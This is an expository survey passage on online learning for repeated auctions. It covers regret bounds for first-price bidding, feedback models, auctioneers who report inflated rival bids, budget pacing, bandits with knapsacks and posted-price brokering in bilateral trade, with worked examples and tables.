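Rivals who run bidding algorithms may not bid according to any fixed distribution. *Learning to Bid Optimally and Efficiently in Adversarial First-price Auctions* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets an adversary choose both the values and the rival bids, and the bidder sees the highest rival bid after every auction. The benchmark cannot include every policy, because if no value occurs twice, some policy matches the highest rival bid exactly in every round. The paper instead compares the bidder with all 1-Lipschitz policies, which never change the bid by more than the value changes, such as "bid half the value" or "bid 0.1 less than the value".

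Hedge can choose among policies in the same way that it chooses among prices. The number of policies needed to approximate every Lipschitz policy to within ε grows exponentially in 1/ε, so Hedge has regret of about √(T/ε) against these policies, and the approximation adds εT. Setting ε = T^(−1/3) balances the two terms and gives total regret of about T^(2/3).

To reach regret of about √T, the algorithm chooses a bid in stages, starting with a wide range of bids and narrowing it at each stage. Within a range of width Δ, the highest bid is a safe choice because it wins whenever a lower bid would have won and pays at most Δ more. Han and colleagues prove that when one of K options is safe in this sense, the regret of Hedge falls from √(T log K) to √(TΔ log K). The late stages have the most policies to tell apart, but their ranges are so narrow that this adds little regret. The total regret is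 of order √T·log T, and a version that organizes the ranges efficiently needs only about √T calculations per round.

The Lipschitz condition excludes policies that jump, including the best policy in the example where the rival bids 0.2 or 0.5. Achddou and colleagues show that if F is smooth enough and its logarithm is strictly concave, as with uniform rival bids, the best policy is Lipschitz with constant 1, so the condition does not exclude it.

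Regret would be linear if the benchmark included every policy whose bid rises with the value. In the proof, a coin toss decides whether the rival bids 0 or 1/8. After the rival bids 0, the adversary makes all later values higher than the current one, and after the rival bids 1/8, it makes them all lower. In hindsight, a policy that steps up from 0 to 1/8 at the right value matches every rival bid. The bidder cannot predict the coin toss, so its best option is to bid 1/8 every time, which costs on average 1/16 more per round than that policy.

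Han and colleagues tested their algorithm on auctions from three websites in which Verizon Media had bid for advertisers between March 24 and April 22, 2020. The datasets, called A, B and C, contain about 0.54, 1.00 and 1.57 million auctions. Each record gives Verizon Media's own estimate of the slot's value, already adjusted for the advertiser's budget, and the minimum bid that would have won. The algorithm competed with three methods that learned from the previous day's auctions:

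- a linear rule that bids a fixed share of the value;
- a curved rule with two adjustable parameters;
- a method that estimates the distribution of rival bids and bids optimally against it.

In dataset A, most rival bids fell on a few prices. The new algorithm learned to bid at those prices and earned about 30% more than its competitors, while the curved rule spread its bids smoothly and won less often. Where rival bids were mostly continuous, the new algorithm beat the curved rule by about 5%. Estimating the distribution worked better on A than on B and C, partly because continuous distributions are harder to estimate. The method also does not account for any correlation between rival bids and the bidder's own value, which was 0.66 in dataset A. These results come from replaying old auctions, so the rivals could not respond to the new bids.

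### When the bidder learns the value only by winning

An advertiser who does not have a good estimate in advance finds out what a slot is worth only when people click on the advertisement or buy something. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study this bidder under four levels of disclosure and compare it with the best single bid. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is:

| Disclosure | Seen after a win | Seen after a loss | Independent rounds, smooth | Independent rounds, any distribution | Adversarial, smooth | Adversarial, any sequence |
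|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | value, rival bid | value, rival bid | √T | √T | √T | T |
| Transparent | value, rival bid | rival bid | √T | √T | √T | T |
| Semi-transparent | value | rival bid | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | T |
| Bandit | value | nothing | T^(2/3) | T | T^(2/3) | T |

**Linear regret.** Under bandit feedback, the bidder can miss a winning bid hidden in an extremely narrow gap, as in the needle-in-a-haystack construction described earlier. By moving the gap, an adversary can force linear regret even on a bidder with full feedback. The adversary starts with the interval from 1/2 to 2/3 and in each round removes two thirds of it, from the bottom or the top depending on a coin toss. It then offers either an item worth 1 with the rival bid at the bottom of the new interval, or a worthless item with the rival bid at the top. A bid that lies inside all the intervals wins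 every item worth 1 and no worthless ones, so it earns at least 1/6 per round. The bidder sees every past interval but cannot predict the next cut, so it earns at most 1/8 per round and its regret is at least T/24.

As with the earlier construction, restricting bids to whole cents removes the problem. If bids range from 0 to 1 dollar, the interval is narrower than a cent after three rounds. The last column of the table is therefore less of a concern in practice than it appears.

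**Regret of order T^(2/3).** The semi-transparent bidder sees values only after wins and rival bids only after losses, so it never sees both from the same auction. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use this gap to hide the bump in expected payoff described earlier. Near one secret bid, they pair the more valuable items with slightly lower rival bids and the less valuable items with slightly higher ones, while leaving the overall distributions of values and of rival bids unchanged. A bidder who bids higher than this wins both kinds of item and sees the usual mix of values, while one who bids lower loses both and sees the usual mix of rival bids. Only a bid near the secret one wins the better items and loses the worse ones, so the bidder has to test about T^(1/3) candidate bids. A bidder who knows the value in advance has both the value and the rival bid whenever it loses, which helps to explain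 why seeing the winning bid was enough for √T regret in that case.

The matching algorithm builds its grid from a sample of rival bids, because these may cluster on a few points that a uniform grid would miss. To collect the sample, it bids 0 for the first T^(2/3) rounds and records the winning bids. It then sorts them and keeps roughly every T^(1/3)-th one as a candidate. With a million rounds, it records 10,000 bids and keeps every hundredth, which gives about 100 candidates. If more than a few per cent of the rival bids are exactly 0.5, 0.5 becomes a candidate.

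Rounding a bid down to the nearest candidate lowers the price, and it changes the result only if the rival bid lies between the original bid and the rounded one, which happens in about 1% of auctions. In the remaining rounds, a standard bandit algorithm chooses among the candidates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the opening rounds, the gaps between candidates and the search for the best candidate each add about 10,000 to the regret.

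If the distributions are smooth, a grid of about T^(1/3) evenly spaced bids is enough. The bidder then does not need to see rival bids, so bandit feedback also allows T^(2/3) regret in the smooth columns.

**Regret of order √T.** The algorithm Exp3.FPA (for "first-price auction") uses the fact that the winner of a transparent auction learns both its own value and the highest competing bid. After a win, the bidder can therefore calculate what every bid would have earned. After a loss, it does not know its value, so it cannot calculate the payoffs of the bids that would have won.

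Exp3.FPA fills this gap in the same way as Exp3, by dividing what it observes by the probability of observing it. Suppose the rival bid is 0.4, the item is worth 0.8, and the algorithm had a probability of 1/2 of bidding at least 0.4. It estimates the payoff of a bid of 0.5 as 0.3/(1/2) = 0.6 if it wins and as zero if it loses. The average estimate is 0.3, which is what a bid of 0.5 would have earned. Hedge then updates its weights with these estimates. With a small extra probability, the algorithm makes the highest bid on its list so that it keeps observing values.

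Exp3 estimates a bid's reward by dividing the observed reward by the probability of choosing that bid, which may be tiny when there are many bids. Exp3.FPA divides instead by the probability of winning, which is the total probability of all the bids that would have won. Its regret against the best of K bids is therefore at most 2√((e−1)T ln K), which depends on K only through ln K. With 1,000 bids and a million rounds, this bound is about 6,900, compared with over 200,000 for Exp3.

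The algorithm can therefore use a very fine grid, and √T evenly spaced bids are enough against a smooth adversary. If the rounds are independent but the distribution is arbitrary, the bidder restarts Exp3.FPA in phases of doubling length and uses all the rival bids seen so far as candidates. Every auction reveals a rival bid, so the bidder does not need to set aside rounds for bidding 0.

Even full feedback cannot reduce worst-case regret below order √T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues mix low-value items, which attract low rival bids, with high-value items, which attract higher ones. They choose the mix so that bidding 1/16, aimed at the low-value items, earns the same on average as bidding 7/16, aimed at the high-value ones. Changing the proportions by about 1/√T makes one of these bids better by on the order of 1/√T per round, and T rounds are too few to tell reliably which one.

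Regret can be much lower when F, the cumulative distribution of the highest rival bid, is regular. Achddou and colleagues consider transparent auctions in which values and rival bids are independent of each other and the logarithm of F is strictly concave. The expected payoff then has a single peak, and if F is also smooth enough, the payoff falls off quadratically on both sides. A bidder who knows F only has to learn the average value. Their algorithm for this case adds a margin for uncertainty to its estimate of the value and makes the bid that would be optimal for that higher value. Its regret is of order (log T)². If the bidder must learn F as well, regret is at most of order T^(1/3+ε) for any ε > 0. When F is irregular, both algorithms still guarantee regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

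### What a platform should disclose

Bidders gain most when the platform announces the winning bid and also shows the winner the highest rival bid. The second disclosure improves the regret rate from T^(2/3) to √T. Google Ad Manager already provides this information by telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. Also telling them the value of the slots they lost would not improve the rate further.

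Announcing the winning bid instead of nothing changes only one entry in the table, from T to T^(2/3). But that entry covers independent rounds with arbitrary distributions, including those where rival bids cluster on a few prices, as they did in Verizon Media's dataset A.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues argue that platforms benefit when advertisers do well, but also note that a platform may not want to publish winning bids, since these reveal its revenue. The table measures only the bidder's losses. A bidder who learns faster also learns sooner how far it can shade its bids, so the disclosure that is best for bidders may not bring the platform the most revenue, especially when all the bidders are learning.

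### Inflated rival bids

All these results assume that the auctioneer reports rival bids honestly. *Do Not Trust the Auctioneer* (Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, 2026) studies an auctioneer that does not. The learner knows its value for the item before bidding, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. When the learner loses, the auctioneer draws a fake bid and reports the higher of the fake bid and the real rival bid.

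In the earlier example, the bidder has a value of 0.8 and rival bids are uniform. If the fake bids are also uniform, a reported bid is below b with probability b², because both the real and the fake bid must be below b. A bidder who trusts these reports maximizes (0.8−b)b² and bids about 0.53 instead of 0.4. Its profit falls from 0.16 to 0.14 per round, while its average payment rises from 0.16 to 0.28. Over a million rounds it earns about 18,000 less, and this loss grows in proportion to T.

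Foscari and colleagues prove that, for any distributions, fake bids of this kind never lower the highest bid that looks optimal. Mixing honest and inflated reports moves that bid part of the way.

A bidder who knows the distribution of the fake bids can correct for them. If a quarter of the fake bids are below 0.5, the reports show only a quarter of the real rival bids below 0.5, so the algorithm counts each report below 0.5 four times. This correction is very noisy when low fake bids are rare, so the algorithm also keeps a second set of estimates based only on its own wins and losses, which the auctioneer cannot falsify. It discards bids using whichever estimates become accurate first.

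Let γ be the probability that the fake bid is low enough not to hide the real one. If the bids still worth considering lie in one region, and the distributions satisfy some regularity conditions, regret is of order

min{T^(2/3), √T·γ^(−1/4)},

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this rate. With a million rounds, this is about 1,000 for honest reports, 3,200 when γ is 1%, and 10,000 when γ is 0.01% or less. At that point, the reports are worthless and the bidder is back to learning from wins and losses alone. The auctioneer can therefore slow down an informed bidder but cannot mislead it indefinitely. How well a bidder can do without knowing the distribution of the fake bids is an open question.

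### Rival bids that change over time

A fixed bid or policy is a weak benchmark when rivals' bids change over time. If rivals bid 0.2 in the first half of the year and 0.6 in the second, no single bid is good in both halves. Hu and colleagues instead compare the bidder's results with those of the best bid for each round. In their setting, the bidder knows its value in advance and sees the highest rival bid after every auction.

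Sublinear regret is impossible against this benchmark if the rival bid can jump unpredictably in every round, so the guarantees depend on how much the rival bid moves. Let L be the number of rounds in which it changes, and V the total size of those changes. Regret is of order L or √(TV), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not need to know L or V in advance.

A bidder achieves the rate L by repeating the last rival bid whenever the item is worth at least that much, since it loses at most 1 each time the rival bid changes. This strategy does badly if the rival bid moves a little in every round, because the bidder loses the item after even a tiny increase. The bidder can instead bid h more than the last rival bid. This margin costs about hT in total, and the rival bid can rise by more than h at most V/h times. The two losses balance at h = √(V/T), which gives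 regret of order √(TV). If the changes add up to 1 over a million rounds, the margin is 0.001 and regret is of order 1,000.

In simulations against rivals who adjusted their bids to stay within a budget, the algorithm outperformed both Hedge and the algorithm tested on the Verizon Media auctions, especially when the budgets were small. But the guarantee is useless when rival bids are independent random draws. With uniform rival bids, for example, the average change from one round to the next is 1/3, so V is about T/3 and the bound is linear in T.

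## Bidding under a budget

An advertiser usually gives a campaign a fixed sum to spend. Money spent on one slot is unavailable for later ones, so the best bid for a single auction may be a poor bid for the campaign. Let B be the budget and ρ = B/T the average budget per round.

Suppose a bidder in second-price auctions values every item at 1, and the highest rival bid is uniform between 0 and 1. Without a budget, the bidder should bid 1, which wins every item at an average price of 1/2. If the budget per round ρ is only 1/8, the same bid uses up the money after a quarter of the rounds, for a total profit of T/8. Bidding 1/2 throughout avoids the expensive items and wins half the auctions at an average price of 1/4, so the money lasts to the end and the profit is 3T/8.

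### A price for money

Finding the right amount to hold back normally requires knowing future values and rival bids. *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (Balseiro and Gur, 2019) presents a method, adaptive pacing, that learns this amount from spending alone. The method puts a price μ on each unit of budget, representing the profit that unit could earn in another round. Winning an item worth v at a price of d then has a net benefit of v − d − μd, or v − (1+μ)d, which is positive when d is below v/(1+μ). In a second-price auction, a bid of v/(1+μ) wins exactly these items without the bidder needing to know d in advance. In the example above, the right μ is 1, because the most expensive item worth buying costs 1/2 and yields a profit of 1/2, a return of 1 per unit of money.

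A bidder that knew all the values and prices beforehand would hardly do better. It would face a knapsack problem, picking the most profitable set of items that fits into the budget. Apart from some budget that may be left over at the end, the solution is to buy items in decreasing order of profit per unit of money, (v−d)/d, until the money runs out. Buying whenever this ratio exceeds some μ is the same as bidding v/(1+μ).

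To find μ, the method uses an upper bound on what this clairvoyant bidder can earn. Its profit equals its net benefits plus μ times its spending, and it spends at most B. For every μ ≥ 0, its profit is therefore at most

Σₜ max(0, vₜ − (1+μ)dₜ) + μB.

The right μ minimizes this bound. In the example, the bound per round is 1/(2(1+μ)) + μ/8, which is smallest at μ = 1. There it equals 3/8, the profit from bidding 1/2.

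Each round contributes one term to the sum and ρμ to the last part of the bound, and the slope of its contribution is ρ − zₜ, where zₜ is the bidder's payment in that round. The bidder can therefore approach the minimum by taking a small step against the slope after each auction:

μₜ₊₁ = max(0, μₜ − ε(ρ − zₜ)).

Spending more than ρ raises μ and lowers later bids, and spending less does the opposite. Here are four rounds with ρ = 0.2 and a very large step size of ε = 1, which makes the changes visible:

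| Round | μ | Value | Bid | Highest rival bid | Payment | Next μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In round 3 the bidder passes up a profit of 0.2 because it has already spent 0.9 against a plan of 0.4. Stanford's business school describes the method as lowering the next bid slightly after a win and raising it slightly after a loss. This is roughly right, but in round 4 the item is so cheap that μ falls even though the bidder wins.

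After four rounds the bidder has spent 1.0 against a plan of 0.8, and μ is ε times the difference. In general, μ is at least ε times the overspending so far. If no item is worth more than 1, then at μ = 4 every bid is at most 0.2, so the bidder cannot spend more than the planned 0.2 in a round and μ stops rising. Over a million rounds with ε = 0.001, overspending can therefore reach at most about 4/0.001 = 4,000, which is the plan for 20,000 rounds, so the money lasts for at least 98% of the campaign. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues point out in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) that this guarantee, due to Balseiro and Gur, holds for any sequence of values and rival bids.

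Advertising platforms now offer this kind of pacing as a standard service. In *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, Afiouni and Kroer (2026) describe how the advertiser enters a budget and a value per click. For each slot, the platform multiplies that value by the predicted click rate and then by a pacing multiplier between 0 and 1, which corresponds to 1/(1+μ).

With ε of order 1/√T, regret against the clairvoyant bidder is of order √T when the rounds are independent draws from one distribution. Balseiro and Gur proved this for values that are independent of rival bids, with further conditions on the shape of the upper bound. *The Best of Many Worlds* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020) removed both restrictions. The independence restriction was serious because, in practice, rivals tend to bid more for slots that the advertiser also values highly. No algorithm can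 improve on √T in the worst case, even if it knows the distribution, so some of the loss comes from not knowing which items will turn up.

The clairvoyant bidder is a much stronger benchmark than a fixed bid, yet the learner needs to see only its own payments. It learns a single number and does not have to try out a grid of bids. Traffic may also follow a daily or weekly pattern. If the rounds come in cycles of length q, each drawn independently from the same distribution, regret is of order √(qT) with a suitable step size.

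### Spend now or save for later

Budgeted bidding is a special case of bandits with knapsacks. In this model, every action earns a payoff and uses up some of a limited resource, such as a shop's stock or a bidder's money, and the game ends when the resource runs out. In the standard version, the learner sees the payoff and the amount of resource used only after acting, whereas a pacing bidder knows the item's value beforehand. The usual benchmark is the best fixed probability distribution over actions, because an action that would use up the resource too soon if taken every time may still be worth taking half the time.

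Sublinear regret against this benchmark is impossible when the rounds are adversarial. For example, suppose a bidder has a budget of 200 and faces 1,000 slots that cost 0.4 each, so the budget covers 500 of them. The first 500 slots each yield a profit of 0.2. The other 500 yield either 0.4 each or nothing, and the bidder cannot tell which until they arrive. If they yield nothing, the benchmark strategy buys every slot it can and earns 100. If they yield 0.4, it buys each slot with probability 1/2 and earns about 150.

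A bidder who buys x of the first 500 slots earns 0.2x in the bad case and 200 − 0.2x in the good one. With x = 400 it earns 80 or 120, four fifths of the benchmark in both cases, and any other x gives a smaller fraction in one of them. The shortfall is 20 or 30 per thousand rounds however long the horizon, so regret is linear. Slivkins states the four-fifths limit as a competitive ratio (the benchmark's earnings divided by the learner's) of at least 5/4. Gaitonde and colleagues call the problem the "spend-or-save dilemma". A clairvoyant bidder saves everything for the second half in the good case and earns 200. Against that benchmark, the best fraction the learner can guarantee falls to two thirds.

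Longer sequences make the dilemma worse. Suppose the budget covers a fifth of the rounds. An adversary can offer up to five batches of items, each big enough to absorb the whole budget and far more profitable than the one before, and can stop after any of them. The bidder must leave at least one batch with no more than a fifth of the budget, and if the adversary stops after that batch, the bidder gets at most about a fifth of what was possible. In second-price auctions with values up to v̄, Balseiro and Gur proved that no algorithm can guarantee a competitive ratio below v̄/ρ. Balseiro and colleagues showed that pacing achieves this ratio with a step size of the same order as for independent rounds, so the bidder does not need to know whether the rounds are independent or adversarial.

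Results for the general model have the same form. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) obtains a ratio of 1/ρ when no action costs more than 1 and the budget is a fixed share of the horizon. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018) proves that for smaller budgets the ratio against the best fixed distribution can grow with the horizon, with a lower bound of order log T.

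The example with 1,000 slots contains only one change, halfway through. A single change in the distribution is enough to force linear regret on a bidder with a budget, although a bidder without one can cope with occasional changes, as Hu and colleagues showed for first-price auctions. Scattered disturbances do less damage, since regret is at most of order √T + r when an adversary alters r of the rounds and the rest are independent draws.

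Gaitonde and colleagues avoid the dilemma by comparing the bidder with a different benchmark, a "perfect pacing sequence", whose multipliers make expected spending equal to ρ in every round. This sequence also does not save budget for a better second half, so the bidder can do nearly as well as long as the sequence's multipliers do not change too much in total. When rounds are independent draws, the benchmark is the best fixed multiplier, and regret is at most of order T^(3/4). This bound is weaker than √T, but it holds for a wide class of auctions, including first-price ones. In simulations with data from Microsoft's Bing advertising platform, where all bidders paced at once, regret against the best fixed multiplier grew more slowly than T^(3/5).

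### Budgets in first-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the price of money works through the usual bid shading. Let F(b) again be the probability that the highest rival bid is at most b. The expected net benefit of a bid b is

(v − (1+μ)b)·F(b) = (1+μ)·(v/(1+μ) − b)·F(b).

The best bid is therefore the one the bidder would make without a budget if the item were worth v/(1+μ). In the earlier example with v = 0.8 and uniform rival bids, a price of μ = 1 lowers the best bid from 0.4 to 0.2. Unlike in a second-price auction, the bidder has to learn F as well as μ.

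Many advertisers bid v/(1+μ) without the extra shading, although this is not optimal. Gaitonde and colleagues defend the practice, arguing that an advertiser outside the platform often cannot see the predicted click rates. Such an advertiser can submit only one number, which the platform multiplies by the click rate.

Bidders in first-price auctions bid less than their values, so even a small budget may not constrain them. *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budgets* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which values and rival bids are both uniform between 0 and 1. Without a budget, the best bid for an item worth v is v/2. The expected payment is then v²/4, which averages 1/12 over all items, so a bidder with a budget of more than 1/12 per round can ignore it.

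In first-price auctions, a clairvoyant who knows every rival bid in advance is too strong a benchmark. Ai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints*, consider values uniform between 0.4 and 1, rival bids uniform between 0 and 0.5, and a budget of 0.5 per round. The clairvoyant would match each rival bid exactly and earn 0.45 per round. A bidder who knows only the distributions can earn at most 0.26 per round, so its regret against the clairvoyant grows linearly even though it has nothing left to learn. Work on first-price auctions therefore compares the learner with the best bidder who knows the distributions but not the draws.

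Ai and colleagues assume that values and rival bids are drawn independently from two unknown distributions of any shape. Their algorithm estimates these distributions, then works backwards to compute the future profit from each possible remaining budget. It can then weigh the profit v − b from winning an item of value v with a bid of b against the future profit lost by having b less to spend. Over T auctions, regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, if the bidder sees the highest rival bid after every auction. If the bidder sees it only after losing, the bound is T^(7/12), which is about 3,200 over a million auctions, compared with 1,000 for √T. Both results require the bidder to discount future profits, and the bounds grow without limit as the discounting disappears.

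Wang and colleagues achieve √T regret without discounting under both kinds of feedback, again up to logarithmic factors. With full information, they assume nothing about the shapes of the two distributions. The algorithm uses the observed rival bids to choose the bid with the highest estimated net benefit, and updates μ using that bid's estimated average cost. With one-sided feedback, it uses Han and colleagues' lists of candidate bids, with the budget-adjusted value v/(1+μ) in place of v. The bidder keeps getting data from low bids only if low adjusted values keep occurring as μ changes. To ensure this, the proof assumes that the density of values has positive upper and lower bounds over the whole range.

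This condition may be stricter than necessary. In simulations with a million rounds and a budget of 10,000, the algorithm also did well with values uniform between 0.25 and 1, which violate the condition. In all the simulations, the algorithm earned more in total than the same method without budget control, which did well at first and then ran out of money.

**Rival bids that depend on the slot.** The results above assume that rivals bid the same way for every slot. *Online Bidding for Contextual First-Price Auctions with Budgets under One-Sided Information Feedback* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models the highest rival bid as αX + Z, where X is an observed feature of the slot that also determines the bidder's value, α is an unknown coefficient, and Z is independent noise with an unknown distribution. The bidder sees the rival bid only after losing, so fitting a line to the observed bids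 would give a biased estimate of α.

Their estimator compares high percentiles instead. For a candidate coefficient a, it subtracts aX from each rival bid and takes the 99th percentile of the remainders, separately for slots with low X and slots with high X. If a equals the true coefficient α, only noise remains and the two percentiles agree. If α is 0.5, a is 0.3 and X is uniform between 0 and 1, the percentile is about 0.1 higher for the slots with high X. The exact sizes of the missing rival bids do not affect the 99th percentile if they all lie below it.

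This estimator, combined with candidate lists and a price for money, again gives regret of order √T up to logarithms, but the assumptions are demanding. For every kind of slot, the rival must outbid the bidder's full value by a fixed margin at least 1% of the time. Even after the largest budget adjustment the theory allows, the value must also stay above the part of the rival's bid that depends on X. With values up to 1 and ρ = 0.2, that adjustment divides the value by 6, so X can account for only a small part of the rival's bid. The density of values must again have positive upper and lower bounds.

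*Learning to Bid with Unknown Private Values in Budget-Constrained First-Price Auctions* (2026) extends the use of a price for money to bidders who must also learn what items are worth to them, with a budget proportional to T. In *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints*, Golrezaei and Sahoo give an algorithm with sublinear regret for auctions of several units in which winners pay their bids. The number of bid combinations grows exponentially with the number of units, but the payoff splits into one part per unit, so the algorithm can search for the best combination as a shortest path through a network.

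**Values that drift.** *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) allows the distribution of values to change in every round. Rival bids still come from one fixed distribution of any shape, and the bidder sees the highest rival bid after every auction. Regret is of order √T + W_T up to logarithms, and no algorithm can improve on this order. W_T measures how much the value distributions vary in Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. If an item's value shifts from 0.60 to 0.61, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, whereas the total variation distance used by Balseiro and colleagues treats the two values as completely different.

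W_T can be proportional to T, as in the example with 1,000 slots. A forecast of how the budget should be divided over time can help the bidder decide how much to save. Regret is then of order √T + V_T, where V_T is the error of the forecast. Wang and Jiang also consider advertisers who must follow a spending plan for each period, and compare the bidder with the best policy that keeps to the same plan on average. Against this benchmark, regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, however much the values drift. But a poor plan lowers the benchmark's earnings too, so a bidder can have low regret and still spend the budget at the wrong times.

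## Setting a price between a buyer and a seller

A broker has to learn about both buyers and sellers, while a bidder or a shopkeeper learns only about the other side of the market. In the standard model, called bilateral trade, a new seller and a new buyer arrive in every round, as drivers and riders do on Uber or Lyft. The seller's valuation s is the least they would accept for an item, and the buyer's valuation b is the most they would pay. The broker posts a price p, and the trade goes ahead if s ≤ p ≤ b.

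The broker's payoff is the gain from trade, which is b − s if the trade happens and zero otherwise. If s = 0.2 and b = 0.7, every price between 0.2 and 0.7 gives a gain of 0.5, and the price only determines how the buyer and seller split it. At a price of 0.8, no trade happens and the gain is zero.

### Why the broker posts a price

The broker could instead ask both sides for their valuations and let them trade whenever b is at least s. But if the price depends on their answers, the seller has a reason to overstate and the buyer to understate. The broker can remove this incentive by paying the seller b and charging the buyer s, because neither trader's report then affects their own price. In the example, however, the broker would pay out 0.7 and take in only 0.2. The budget balance requirement rules out such subsidies.

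Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, for some populations of buyers and sellers, no mechanism can simultaneously bring about every worthwhile trade, give both sides a reason to be honest, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and run without a subsidy. This holds even if the designer knows the distributions of the valuations.

A posted price gives up some worthwhile trades but keeps the other three properties. *Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is the only option under the strictest versions of honesty and voluntary participation if the broker may neither subsidise trades nor profit from them. If the broker may profit, other mechanisms are possible, but some posted price always does at least as well. The usual benchmark is therefore the best fixed price. If both valuations are independent and uniform between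 0 and 1, a price p creates an average gain of p(1−p)/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/8 at p = 1/2. Completing every worthwhile trade would create an average gain of 1/6, so even a broker who already knows the best price misses a quarter of the possible gain.

### What two answers leave out

*Bilateral Trade* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) introduced regret analysis to this problem and studied two kinds of feedback. With full feedback, the broker sees both valuations after the round, as it would if the traders submitted sealed bids. The traders have no reason to lie, because their bids affect only the prices that later traders face. With two-bit feedback, the broker sees only whether each trader accepted the posted price.

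Suppose the broker posts a price of 0.5 and both sides accept. The seller's and buyer's valuations may be 0 and 1, for a gain of 1, or 0.49 and 0.51, for a gain of 0.02. The broker can't tell these cases apart from the acceptances alone. This is less information than bandit feedback provides, so an algorithm such as Exp3 doesn't observe the payoff it needs.

Yes-or-no answers can still reveal the average gain. When a trade happens at price p, the gain consists of the seller's share, p − s, and the buyer's share, b − p. The seller's share is the length of the range of prices below p that the seller would also have accepted. The buyer's share is the length of the corresponding range above p. Let S and B be the random valuations of the seller and the buyer. Averaging over the population gives

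expected gain at p = ∫₀ᵖ P(S ≤ λ, B ≥ p) dλ + ∫ₚ¹ P(S ≤ p, B ≥ λ) dλ.

The right-hand side contains only probabilities of acceptance. But each probability involves two different prices in the same round, λ for one side and p for the other, and the broker can post only one.

If the two valuations are independent, each joint probability is a product, and the formula becomes

P(B ≥ p) · ∫₀ᵖ P(S ≤ λ) dλ + P(S ≤ p) · ∫ₚ¹ P(B ≥ λ) dλ.

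The broker can learn the two probabilities outside the integrals by posting p. The integrals depend on how people respond to other prices, but the broker can estimate them for every p from the same sample of responses.

The algorithm Scouting Bandits first estimates the integrals by posting prices drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for T^(2/3) rounds. For every q, the share of these rounds in which the price was below q and the seller accepted is an estimate of the seller's integral at q. The algorithm then runs an ordinary bandit method on about T^(1/3) grid prices. The payoff it uses for posting q is the estimated buyer's integral at q if the seller accepts, plus the estimated seller's integral at q if the buyer accepts.

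With uniform valuations, both integrals at q = 1/2 are 1/8. The credit is 1/4 if both sides accept, 1/8 if one does, and zero if neither does. The credit averages 1/8, the true expected gain, even though the algorithm gives credit in some rounds without a trade.

With a million rounds, the broker uses 10,000 for scouting and then compares 100 prices. Scouting, the errors in the integrals, the gaps in the grid and the bandit phase each add about 10,000 to the regret, constants aside, so regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3). The gaps add this little only if the expected gain changes gradually with the price, which follows if the joint density of the valuations is bounded above. Estimating the acceptance probabilities separately at every grid price would give regret of order T^(3/4).

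No algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) regret under these assumptions. In the proof, either of two prices may be the best, depending on how many sellers have valuations near 0 rather than near 1/6. The broker can learn this proportion only by posting a price between 0 and 1/6, which most sellers reject. If the proportions differ by ε, the broker must post such a price about 1/ε² times, for a total loss of about 1/ε², while choosing the wrong one of the two candidate prices loses about εT. The two losses are equal at ε = T^(−1/3), where both are T^(2/3).

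### Where one price is not enough

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues worked out the minimax rate for a broker who posts one price per round:

| Valuations | Full feedback | Two-bit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rounds, seller and buyer independent, bounded density | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Independent rounds, bounded density | √T | T |
| Independent rounds, seller and buyer independent | √T | T |
| Independent rounds, any joint distribution | √T | T |
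| Adversarial | T | T |

A broker with full feedback can achieve regret of order √T by posting the price that would have produced the largest total gain from trade in past rounds. This method doesn't use a grid of prices, so it doesn't need a smoothness assumption. The proven bound has a constant of more than a million in front of √T, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that a conjectured inequality, if true, would reduce it to below 11.

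**Correlated valuations.** The broker may be unable to see who would have traded with whom. Consider two populations, each with three equally likely pairs, written as the seller's valuation and then the buyer's:

| Population | Pairs | Average gain at 0.35 | Average gain at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.4), (0.3, 1), (0.6, 0.7) | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| B | (0, 0.7), (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, 1) | 0.27 | 0.37 |

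Both populations contain the same sellers and the same buyers, matched differently. At every price, each combination of answers is as frequent in A as in B. At 0.5, for example, a third of the pairs trade, a third contain only a willing seller, and a third contain only a willing buyer. The broker therefore cannot tell which population it faces, and it loses 0.1 in every round it guesses wrong. The published proof spreads similar valuations over short intervals to keep the density bounded, and obtains a regret of at least T/24.

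Without a bound on the density of the valuations, the learner may have to find one exact price. Suppose the seller's valuation is 0 or x and the buyer's is x or 1, each with probability 1/2, where x is a number close to 1/2 that the learner doesn't know. A price of exactly x makes every trade possible and yields an average gain from trade of 1/2 per round. Any other price loses about 1/8 per round on average, and yes-or-no answers cannot locate x exactly.

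Even with full feedback, an adversary can keep the broker well below the best fixed price by repeatedly shrinking an interval, as in the first-price auction. In each round, the adversary sends either a seller with valuation 0 and a buyer with valuation near 1/2, or a seller with valuation near 1/2 and a buyer with valuation 1. It chooses a pair for which the broker has at most an even chance of posting a price that both accept. The best fixed price produces gains from trade of about 1/2 in every round, while the broker averages at most about 1/4.

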